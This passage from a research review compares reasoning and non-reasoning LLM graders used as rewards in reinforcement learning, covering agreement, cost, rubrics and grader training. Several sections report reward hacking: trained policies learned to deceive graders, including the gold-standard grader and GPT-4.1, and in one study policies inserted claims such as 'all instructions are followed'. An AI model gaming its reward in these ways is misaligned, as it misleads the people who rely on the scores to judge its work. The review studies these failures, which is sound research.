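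With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning graders, the gold standard's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning grader, which has 1.7 billion parameters, eventually declined, but they peaked higher and declined less than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

Liu and colleagues then varied how the graders learned to reason. For the lower-effort settings, they distilled shorter chains of thought from the gold standard. They trained another variant with reinforcement learning alone. They also gave a non-reasoning grader rubrics the gold standard had written for each prompt. The table lists these graders by their agreement with the gold standard on 738 fixed answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha times 100.

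| Grader | Average thinking tokens | Agreement | Policies under the gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0 | 89.7 | Hacked the grader |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 982 | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0 | 87.8 | Hacked the grader |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 200 | 86.0 | Between low and high effort |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | – | 86.0 | Hacked the grader |
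| 4B, distilled, high effort | – | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | – | 85.1 | Hacked the grader |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 43 | 79.9 | Hacked the grader more than at medium effort |

Agreement on fixed answers is a poor predictor of how well a grader will work in training. The grader with the highest agreement failed, while one nearly four points below it succeeded. Three graders scored within 0.1 points of one another but had three different outcomes. Among the three distilled 8-billion-parameter graders, however, more effort was associated with both higher agreement and less hacking.

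A plausible explanation is that many rules can reproduce the gold standard's scores on ordinary answers. A grader that learns only from scores may learn a rule such as "long, well-organised answers are good", which fails when the policy writes bad answers that are long and well organised. The chains of thought show what the gold standard checked before giving each score, so a grader trained on them is more likely to score unusual answers as the gold standard would.

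The rubrics did raise the agreement of the original 14-billion-parameter model, before any training as a grader, from 41.7 to 60.9. But the grader used them only to give a single overall mark. Liu and colleagues did not test a grader that gives a separate verdict on each criterion, which is how most rubric training works.

### What the successful policies had learned

Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the successful policies had learned to deceive graders, including the gold-standard grader and GPT-4.1, which grades answers on the public benchmark Arena-Hard.

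One of these policies, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%, and a model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 36.4%. The gold standard kept giving high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the deception.

The rising scores therefore don't show that the policies improved. Some of the slow gains in the first several hundred steps may have been real, but the gold standard's scores aren't enough to tell, and no humans rated the answers.

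The narrower result that holds up is that reasoning made the grader a closer copy of the gold standard. A non-reasoning grader has weaknesses that the gold standard lacks, so a policy that exploits them scores lower under the gold standard. A reasoning grader trained on the gold standard's chains of thought has fewer weaknesses of its own, but training continued until the policies exploited weaknesses that the two shared, so the gold standard's own errors became the limit.

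This also weakens the common method of detecting reward hacking by comparing the training grader with a stronger reference grader. If the policy deceives both, their scores rise together. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by using a panel of graders from three companies. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold standard and GPT-4.1 both came from OpenAI, so the benchmark scores don't show whether the same answers would deceive another company's grader.

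### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) found the same gap between accuracy and training value among graders that all reason. It compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically to grade. Both graders pick the better of two answers, and their scores were within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. Yet a Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained against Qwen3-14B and collapsed when trained against RRM-32B, while its reward rose steadily in both runs.

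The difference lay in the graders' reasons. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. The better answer offers comfort, and the worse one lectures on the biology of anxiety. One grader picked the better answer but gave its bulleted list as the reason, so a policy trained against that grader would learn to write lists.

Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each verdict and check whether the grader's reasons matched it. On the benchmark HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B for 40%, and GPT-OSS-120B, the gold standard in the previous experiment, for 38%. This supports the idea that a faithful copy of GPT-OSS-120B would inherit serious weaknesses, although Gemini 3 Pro may have marked reasons as wrong because they differed from its own.

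Thinking usually improved the reasons. It reduced the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 44.8% to 34.9% for Qwen3-4B, but increased it from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Training usually rewards a reasoning grader whenever its verdict is right. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded correct verdicts only if the reasons also matched the reference, accuracy rose to 76.3% and the share with wrong reasons fell to 29.2%.

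They trained Qwen3-8B policies against the resulting graders and tested them on eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks have answers or requirements that a program can check, and language models grade the other three. Averaging the published scores within each group shows where the gains came from.

| Training grader | Program-checked benchmarks | Model-graded benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
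| Qwen3-8B, not trained to grade | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, not trained to grade | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Rewarding the reasons gave better policies than rewarding verdicts alone, in both groups and at both sizes. But no grader raised the average on the program-checked benchmarks above its starting level. All the improvement was on benchmarks graded by another model, including Arena-Hard. The training prompts came from general chat, so large gains in mathematics would have been surprising. Still, these scores can't rule out that the policies partly learned to get higher grades without giving better answers.

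Lai and colleagues found that, across the graders they tested, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' average scores. The share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. With so few graders, most of them versions of the same two models, the exact figures mean little, but the difference is large. The difference also fits Liu and colleagues' result, since distillation, unlike reinforcement learning alone, trains a grader on the reasons for a score.

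### A gold standard that does not reason

Raychev and colleagues found nearly the opposite in creative writing. Their gold standard was a Qwen3-32B model trained on readers' votes for Reddit stories to choose, without reasoning, the better of two stories. They trained smaller graders on its choices, some with reasoning and some without. The reasoning graders matched its choices more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

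However, policies trained against non-reasoning graders reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67% under the gold standard. Policies trained against reasoning graders also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 130 points compared with 60.

Training the grader for longer could make the resulting policy worse. A reasoning grader saved after 250 steps trained a better policy than one saved after 300 steps, even though it agreed with the gold standard on fewer pairs (79.2% versus 82.3%).

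The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning graders with reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. Policies hacked the graders that Liu and colleagues had trained in much the same way. The gold standard produced no chains of thought to distil.

In both studies, the graders that worked best were those whose method most resembled the gold standard's. Graders that imitated the gold standard's reasoning did best when it reasoned, and graders that answered immediately did best when it did the same. Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences may explain part of their result. If so, neither study shows which grader produces better writing. A second model compared policies trained with reasoning and non-reasoning graders on 80 prompts. It preferred the non-reasoning graders' policies on 42, which is too close to an even split to show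 which policies are better.

A policy also got high ratings despite an obvious fault. In one of the runs with a non-reasoning grader, 94% of the best-rated policy's stories began with the same line.

### Does the result carry over to rubrics?

Both studies used overall scores or comparisons. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested graders that judge one criterion at a time, using medical and scientific rubrics. The grader was prompted to write a critique before its verdict, to write one afterwards, or to give only the verdict. GPT-OSS-120B then scored the trained policies.

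When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was the grader, having it write a critique before its verdict produced a better policy than having it give only a verdict in three of eight comparisons, a worse one in four, and the same score in one. Asking for the critique after the verdict beat asking for it first in all eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader can write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. But a critique written after the verdict can't have improved the verdict, so some of the differences must come from the prompt's wording or from chance.

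This is only weak evidence about reasoning models. The 3-billion-parameter grader had not learned to reason at length. The study's other grader, GPT-OSS-20B, reasons before its visible output whatever format the prompt requests, and the order made little difference to it.

The same study also tested having GPT-OSS-20B rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. This made the grader less accurate in every setting, but training against it produced a better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the ratings led to fewer ties.

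Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used probes as graders, which produce no written output. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. They trained the probes on GPT-4o's verdicts and used them to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on scientific questions. GPT-4o graded the resulting policy. The macro-F1 scores in the table come from probes of the same design trained on more data.

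| Grader | Macro-F1 against GPT-4o | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model that writes its verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training against the probe with the highest agreement produced the worst policy, even worse than training against the grader with by far the lowest agreement. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly the same extreme score. This is the problem of low reward variance that Razin and colleagues described.

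Xie and colleagues also had members of their research team compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The team members preferred the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe to the original on 72 of 100 questions. The policy's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

A grader with no chain of thought can therefore produce real improvement, at least when the policy starts from a model that has never learned to follow instructions. The training run took about nine hours. Liu and colleagues' runs took about 120 hours, although on different hardware, and gave the policies far more time to find a grader's weaknesses. The human comparison also leaves out the policy trained by the 8-billion-parameter grader, so it doesn't show whether people would rank the graders as GPT-4o did.

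### Reasoning graders in use

Developers adopted reasoning graders before anyone had carefully compared them with non-reasoning graders. In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that a reward model filters the examples the model first learns from and can then supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI's work as a success for reasoning graders in safety training, but say that no one had yet systematically studied such graders in policy training.

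Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, used a reasoning grader for questions with short known answers in subjects such as physics, chemistry and finance. A program that compares text rejects "4.9 N·m" when the reference answer is "4.9 J", although the two units are equivalent. Ma and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on judgements from Gemini 2.0 Flash to write a short chain of thought and then decide whether two answers match. A correct answer earned

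reward = 1 − 0.05 × min(10, difference in length from the reference answer)

so its reward lay between 0.5 and 1. An output with no recognisable final answer earned −0.5.

After training on a set of about 230,000 such questions, a 4-billion-parameter policy improved from 51.6% to 62.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and from 26.3% to 42.9% on GPQA Diamond. Both benchmarks have answer keys, so the gains can't come from exploiting the grader, which makes them better evidence of real improvement than any result from open-ended tasks. But the grader only had to decide whether a short answer matched a reference, and the researchers compared it with a rule-based program, not with a model that grades without reasoning first.

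For such questions, a grader may not be necessary. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) instead trains the policy to make the reference answer more probable after its own reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, GPQA and other benchmarks, this method matched or outperformed training with a model grader.

On open-ended tasks, the reported successes are harder to interpret. *CE-RM* (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy with a 4-billion-parameter grader that writes out its evaluation. With four grader samples per judgement, the policy scored higher than the larger Qwen3-14B on Arena-Hard. Given Liu and colleagues' experiment, a high score on that benchmark is not enough to show that a policy writes better answers.

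Developers may also stop training long before a policy has time to learn such deception. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes training against a model grader and keeping the policy from step 20 to limit drift. That policy gained 5.8 points on GPQA Diamond and 13.2 on a programming benchmark. A different checkpoint scored higher with the grader, so the developers gave up some measured reward. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the sharp rise came only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a short run would not have revealed it.

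### An experiment that would settle the question

To isolate the effect of reasoning, a decisive experiment would have to compare two graders trained from the same model on the same verdicts, one that reasons before answering and one that answers at once. *EnGRICH* (2026) shows how to control the other variables. It trained policies from the same starting point against four frozen graders, and kept the grading prompt and token budget the same.

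The comparison should also include a non-reasoning grader, perhaps a larger model, that matches the reasoning grader's agreement on fixed answers. If the reasoning grader still trained a better policy, higher agreement alone could not be the cause.

Researchers could test whether a grader copies its teacher's weaknesses by distilling reasoning from two unrelated teachers into separate graders. Each teacher would score the policies trained with either grader. A policy that one teacher rates highly and the other rates poorly has probably learned the first teacher's preferences. Unrelated teachers can share a weakness, however, so experts have to make the final comparison. They should judge the policies' answers both as a whole and against the rubric criteria, without knowing which grader was used to train each policy. About 200 comparisons, each on a different prompt, would give an 80% chance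 of detecting a 60–40 preference.

The experts should compare answers from several points in training, because a policy may improve at first and learn to deceive later. Some prompts should also have an answer key that is withheld from the grader. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used such a key to compare the reward with the truth for all 25,600 answers a policy wrote in each run. With the study's calibrated grader, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. A similar comparison for reasoning and non-reasoning graders would show when each starts to overrate the policy.

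Finally, the experiment needs rubrics in fields such as medicine and law, several runs per grader and at least 1,000 steps per run. If experts preferred the reasoning grader's policies throughout training, the case for reasoning graders would no longer depend on another model's scores. If experts preferred those policies only early in training, reasoning graders would still be useful, but only with a reliable way to decide when to stop training.

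## What does a reasoning grader cost, and where is the money best spent?

A reasoning grader costs more than one that gives its verdict immediately because it writes more. In rubric training, it may write a chain of thought for every criterion of every answer. The total cost depends on how many verdicts a run needs, how much the grader reads for each one, and which model does the grading.

### The sum for one training step

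Zhou and colleagues published enough detail about RuscaRL to work out the cost of a step. Each step has 64 prompts with 8 answers each, and a rubric has 11.5 criteria on average. The grader judges one criterion per call, so a step takes

64 × 8 × 11.5 = 5,888 calls

The policy ran on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), and the grader, Qwen3-32B with thinking switched off, ran on a second machine. In each training step, writing the answers took about 40 seconds, grading them 60 seconds and updating the policy 15 seconds. Even without reasoning, grading took just over half of the 115-second step. A full run of five passes through 4,500 prompts takes about 350 steps and 11 hours, and requires about 2.07 million verdicts.

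The next table shows how much the grader would write, and what it would cost, at three verdict lengths. The costs are based on each call reading 1,700 tokens of instructions, question, answer and criterion, at $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.31 per million written. Those are roughly the 2025 prices of GPT-OSS-120B, derived from the ProfBench costs below. The costs include no discount for text that the grader has already read.

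| Tokens per verdict | Written per step | Written per run | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,888 | 2.1 million | $250 |
| 200 | 1.2 million | 414 million | $370 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 million | 2.1 billion | $890 |

Both longer lengths are realistic. On ProfBench, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 84 tokens per verdict at low effort and 439 at high effort, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 967. RuscaRL's grader probably falls between the first two rows, because it is prompted to give an explanation before each verdict.

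At 1,000 tokens per verdict, the grader generates almost three times as many tokens as the policy's maximum of 512 answers at 4,096 tokens each. But it costs less than four times as much as a one-token grader, because both graders must reread the whole answer for every criterion. A discount for repeated text makes reading cheaper, which raises the relative cost of reasoning.

### Measured prices and hardware

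Wang and colleagues recorded what each grader cost on about 3,500 ProfBench verdicts. The overall score is macro-F1 minus the measure of bias.

| Grader | Reasoning | Overall score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Low effort | 76.7 | $0.50 |
| Kimi K2 | None | 75.2 | $0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | High effort | 75.4 | $0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking on | 78.1 | $7.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 75.4 | $11.31 |
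| GPT-5 | High effort | 76.0 | $30.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking on | 78.2 | $41.46 |

The price of grading depends far more on which model is used than on whether it reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote only one token per verdict but cost 23 times as much as GPT-OSS-120B reasoning at low effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 83 times as much as GPT-OSS-120B and scored 1.5 points higher. At these prices, RuscaRL's 2.07 million verdicts would cost roughly $300 with GPT-OSS-120B and $24,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

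Developers who run their own grader need GPUs for it. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning grader, although the grader had at most 8 billion parameters. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so grading alone used about 3,840 GPU-hours. Training the grader took another 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, judging by the running times they report. Because of the cost, they tested reasoning graders only up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 14 billion for non-reasoning graders.

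Those graders gave each answer one overall mark. Judging 11.5 criteria separately would have needed 11.5 times as many calls. Pairwise grading also needs more calls, because 8 answers form 28 pairs. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise grader took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware.

### Faster grading with the same verdicts

Zhou and colleagues tried to save time with a lighter grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a fraction of its parameters for each token. Grading time fell from 60 to 18 seconds per step, but the trained policy's HealthBench score fell from 56.4 to 48.9. That loss is more than a fifth of what training had gained, though they call it slight.

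Overlapping the work saves almost as much time and should cost no accuracy. In the basic arrangement, the grader's machine waits while the policy writes, and the policy's machine waits while the grader works. If each answer goes to the grader as soon as it is finished, the step takes

max(writing time, grading time) + update time = max(40, 60) + 15 = 75 seconds

Switching to the lighter grader without overlapping gives 73 seconds. Doing both gives 55 seconds, and grading then adds nothing to the step time. The formula slightly underestimates the time, since the last answers to finish still need grading, but overlapping is clearly the first change to make. It also gives the grader time to reason, because grading that takes no longer than the policy takes to write its answers doesn't lengthen the step, though it still requires hardware.

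Another option is to grade the whole rubric in one call. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that this cut the cost of three inexpensive reasoning graders by about 45% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These savings are much smaller than the drop in the number of calls would suggest. Grading several criteria together can also greatly reduce accuracy on long material, as the tests on coding transcripts showed.

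### Small graders and decision models

Xie and colleagues trained a specialised grader, a 1.7-billion-parameter probe, that needed 2.3 hours of grading time over a training run. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes its verdicts needed 25 hours and produced a worse policy. The probe learned from 3,766 GPT-4o verdicts, which cost about $2.43. But using the probe shortened the whole run by only 21%, from 11.2 to 8.9 hours, because many grading calls ran in parallel and the other stages took as long as before.

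A probe's accuracy depends on how much the answers resemble those it was trained on. When Xie and colleagues added answers from two other model families, the probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. A probe trained on science rubrics reached 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. A policy's answers also change during training, so a probe that starts out accurate may need new labels later.

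Decision models are a commercial version of the same idea. They read an answer and a set of questions and return a probability for each permitted reply, without writing any text. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with the three reasoning graders on 5,003 human-labelled judgements from seven benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, HealthBench and RiceChem (students' chemistry answers), use only yes-or-no criteria, as most rubric training does. The table gives each grader's percentage of correct verdicts on these two and the cost of judging all 5,003 items.

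| Grader | RiceChem | HealthBench | Cost relative to Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% | 325 |

Jev judged everything for six cents. It was compared with each reasoning grader on each of nine sets of answers, and was significantly worse in 4 of the 27 comparisons and significantly better in 4. The Decider was worse in 5 and better in 8. Many of the other comparisons were inconclusive, so they don't prove that the graders are equally accurate. Higher reasoning effort raised Gemini's cost from 325 to 675 times Jev's but didn't change the overall pattern of results.

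Rao and Callison-Burch did not train any policies. A grader that returns probabilities produces fewer ties, which is an apparent advantage in training. But Xie and colleagues' most accurate probe trained the worst policy, so a decision model's accuracy on fixed answers is weak evidence of how well it would train a policy.

### Sending only some criteria to a reasoning grader

If reasoning helps with only some criteria, a designer can pay for it only on those criteria. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B at high effort on physics, chemistry and style criteria and at low effort on everything else. This combination scored 78.2 on ProfBench for $0.70, matching Gemini 2.5 Pro at a sixtieth of the price. However, they chose the rule after seeing which effort level did better on each type of criterion, and they tested it on the same verdicts. The 1.5-point gain over low effort alone is therefore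 probably an overestimate.

Routing can also depend on the first grader's confidence. In a cascade, a cheap grader judges everything and passes its least confident verdicts to a better one. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with Jev as the first grader. The cascade matched the best reasoning grader at less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets, including 7% on RiceChem and 16% on HealthBench.

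The cascades saved money but hardly improved accuracy, because the graders make the same mistakes. Even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight, no cascade beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's most confident errors on criteria with graded levels and found that the reasoning grader had given the same wrong answer in 96% of cases. About 50% would be expected if their errors were independent.

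Training would probably make this worse. A cascade never rechecks a verdict when the first grader is confident, so a policy that learned to make Jev confidently wrong would keep its reward. Sending a random sample of confident verdicts to the second grader would help reveal such errors, but only where the second grader doesn't make the same ones.

### Judging fewer criteria

Many verdicts have no effect on what the policy learns. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group. When the reward is a weighted sum, such a criterion adds the same amount to every answer's reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

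Their method, Rubric Response Theory, tries to predict which criteria will tell the answers apart. It borrows a model from educational testing in which every answer has a quality z, and every criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. The probability that an answer meets the criterion is

P = Φ(u), where u = a × (z − b)

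and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A verdict on that criterion then provides

information = a² × φ(u)² ÷ (P × (1 − P))

where φ is the normal density. If a is 1, a criterion that an answer has an even chance of meeting provides 0.64 units of information, and one that it has a 98% chance of meeting provides 0.12. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and criterion. After each round of verdicts, the method re-estimates the quality of the answers and picks the criterion with the most information about the group as a whole. The estimated quality also replaces the weighted sum as the reward.

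Yazdani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on four sets of rubrics. The scores below are the average percentage of criteria that the trained policies met.

| Reward | Criteria judged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | All | 73.4 |
| Weighted sum | Random half | 71.1 |
| Estimated quality | All | 74.6 |
| Estimated quality | Most informative 80% | 74.3 |
| Estimated quality | Most informative half | 73.3–73.5 |
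| Estimated quality | Random half | 73.0 |

Grading only the most informative half of the rubric criteria cut grading time by 49% and the length of a training step by 24% to 29%, with about the same result as ordinary training on full rubrics. The new reward was mostly responsible for matching that result. With that reward, choosing the criteria carefully instead of at random added less than half a point, and each result comes from a single training run.

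The selection rule also has a risk that average scores may hide. Almost every answer about a vomiting child will avoid recommending antibiotics, so a criterion that penalizes recommending them provides little information and is likely to go unchecked. If an answer does recommend them, the policy may receive no penalty. A designer could avoid this by always checking the safety criteria.

### What developers choose

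Researchers at companies have often chosen graders that are cheap, fast and don't reason at length. Rezaei and colleagues, at Scale AI, compared candidate graders on accuracy and cost and chose GPT-4.1-mini as the best compromise. Yazdani and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, used GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off. Zhou and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, kept Qwen3-32B, in non-thinking mode, because larger graders added almost nothing. These are research runs on small policies, and the companies may choose differently for the models they sell.

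Rezaei and colleagues used a reasoning model to add criteria to the rubric, but not to grade with it. At each step, o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers to a prompt and proposed about eight new criteria, which GPT-4.1-mini then applied. This improved results by up to 8% over training with the original human-written rubrics alone. The extra criteria also raise the cost of grading, since a rubric that grows from 18 criteria to 26 needs 44% more calls if each criterion is graded separately.

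### A better grader, a better rubric or more training?

Zhou and colleagues changed the grader, the rubric and the training method separately while keeping the same 7-billion-parameter policy, which allows a rough comparison of the three changes. The policy scored 56.4 on HealthBench when trained with the standard set-up, which used Qwen3-32B as the grader.

| Change to the standard set-up | HealthBench score | Difference |
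|---|---|---|
| Larger grader (Qwen3-235B-A22B) | 56.6 | +0.2 |
| Reasoning grader (GPT-OSS-120B) | 56.6 | +0.2 |
| Lighter grader (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 48.9 | −7.5 |
| Half of the criteria deleted | 48.1 | −8.3 |
| Vague criteria added | 49.8 | −6.6 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 49.3 | −7.1 |
| Rubric never shown to the policy | 52.0 | −4.4 |
| Policy first imitates GPT-4.1's answers | 56.9 | +0.5 |

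A grader that is too weak hurts results about as much as a badly incomplete rubric. Once the grader is good enough, a larger or reasoning grader brings no measurable improvement, while flaws in the rubric still lower scores by 7 or 8 points. Letting the policy see part of the rubric early in training added 4.4 points and required no extra grading.

The comparison somewhat favours the rubric. HealthBench tests answers against the same kind of physicians' criteria used in training, so deleting criteria makes the training less like the test. The table also shows the gain from using a good rubric instead of a damaged one, which may be larger than the gain from improving a good rubric further. And at about 350 steps, the runs were much shorter than those in which Liu and colleagues saw the advantage of reasoning graders emerge.

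Expert rubrics are also expensive. Wang and colleagues report that a professional spent 10 to 20 hours on each ProfBench task, writing the prompt and rubric and marking three answers. At an assumed $100 an hour, the $24,000 needed to grade a whole RuscaRL run with Gemini 2.5 Pro would pay for only 12 to 24 such tasks. Replacing thousands of rubrics would cost far more than upgrading the grader. But a rubric can be reused in every later run, while grading must be paid for each time. A developer can also start with the few criteria that experts disagree on or that no answer ever meets.

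Longer training is the least reliable of the three ways to spend money. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked less than halfway through the run. In Liu and colleagues' runs, training continued for another 20 to 50 hours on 64 GPUs after the policies had learned to deceive their graders.

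## What can be done when no available grader is reliable enough?

Paying more for grading helps only if a better grader exists. On some criteria, even the best available grader makes too many mistakes, or makes mistakes that a policy can exploit. A developer can then look for the grader's weaknesses, train it on expert verdicts, change the reward so that the grader's errors do less damage, or stop relying on the grader for some criteria.

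### Testing a grader on the judgements it will have to make

A grader that is good at one kind of judgement may be poor at another. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) tested five candidate graders on five kinds of judgement about 40 medical answers from an untrained policy. The table shows how strongly each candidate's judgements correlated with the reference, which was the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The last kind of judgement sets the minimum a sentence must contribute to the rubric to count as needed.

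| Grader | Is the criterion met? | Which answer is better? | Is the sentence needed? | Is the sentence true? | Where is the cut-off? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
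| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The two Qwen models are almost equally good at deciding whether an answer meets a criterion, but the smaller one is much better at spotting false sentences. Ryu and colleagues needed both abilities, so they chose the smaller model. No candidate was good at deciding which sentences an answer needs. The sample is small, and because the reference verdicts came from models, the test shows which candidate best imitates frontier models. A developer would also need to repeat the test on answers from later in training.

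*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tests for a specific error: giving credit for something the answer doesn't contain. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. A criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

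To measure how often this happens, they had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, each in two ways. One edit removed everything the criterion required but kept the generic statements around it. The other removed generic statements and kept the required content. The training graders then judged both versions.

| Grader | Still gave credit without the required content | Still gave credit without generic statements |
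|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The two columns are rough estimates of f, the chance that a grader passes a bad answer, and t, the chance that it passes a good one. Here t − f is only 0.11 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.25 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4o-mini looked far better in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, where it passed roughly 15% of unmet criteria on the untrained policy's answers. The deletion test is harder because it uses only criteria that the grader has already passed, and because the edited answers still sound relevant. The second difficulty also arises in training, since the policy learns to write answers that sound relevant.

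The deletion test needs no expert, because the edit determines the correct verdict. But it depends on the editing model removing all the required content, and it can't show whether a grader accepts content that is present but false.

### Training the grader on expert verdicts

The most direct way to improve a grader is to train it on many correct verdicts. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, does this for instruction following. Annotators marked whether each model answer met each criterion and gave a reason. The researchers first trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these judgements on about 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward equal to the share of criteria on which the grader matched the annotator.

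The grader's F1 against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training. A policy trained with the improved grader satisfied every criterion on 58.1% of the benchmark's prompts, up from 51.4%, but o3-mini graded those responses. On IFEval, which a program checks, the score rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, though there was little room for improvement.

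He and colleagues also found the trained grader harder to exploit than the original, but they compared the two only by reading examples. In early runs, the policy learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed". They addressed this partly by adding to every rubric a criterion that forbids such self-evaluation.

Their prompts avoid questions of fact, so the annotators needed careful reading more than expertise. A similar data set for medicine would require doctors to mark answers to thousands of prompts, and it might go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that developers often prefer fine-tuned graders to prompted frontier models because fine-tuned graders are smaller, more accurate and less prone to common biases. But these graders, like Xie and colleagues' probes, may lose accuracy on unfamiliar answers.

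Showing the grader one expert-marked example takes much less data. ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses a method called ShotJudge. For each task, experts mark an answer by GPT-5 against the rubric and explain every verdict. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sees this marked answer before it judges another model's answer to the same task. The grader's preference agreed with the experts' more often than it disagreed, by 52 percentage points, which means 76% agreement if there were no ties. *Xpertbench* reports that graders without an example did significantly worse, but gives no figures for them.

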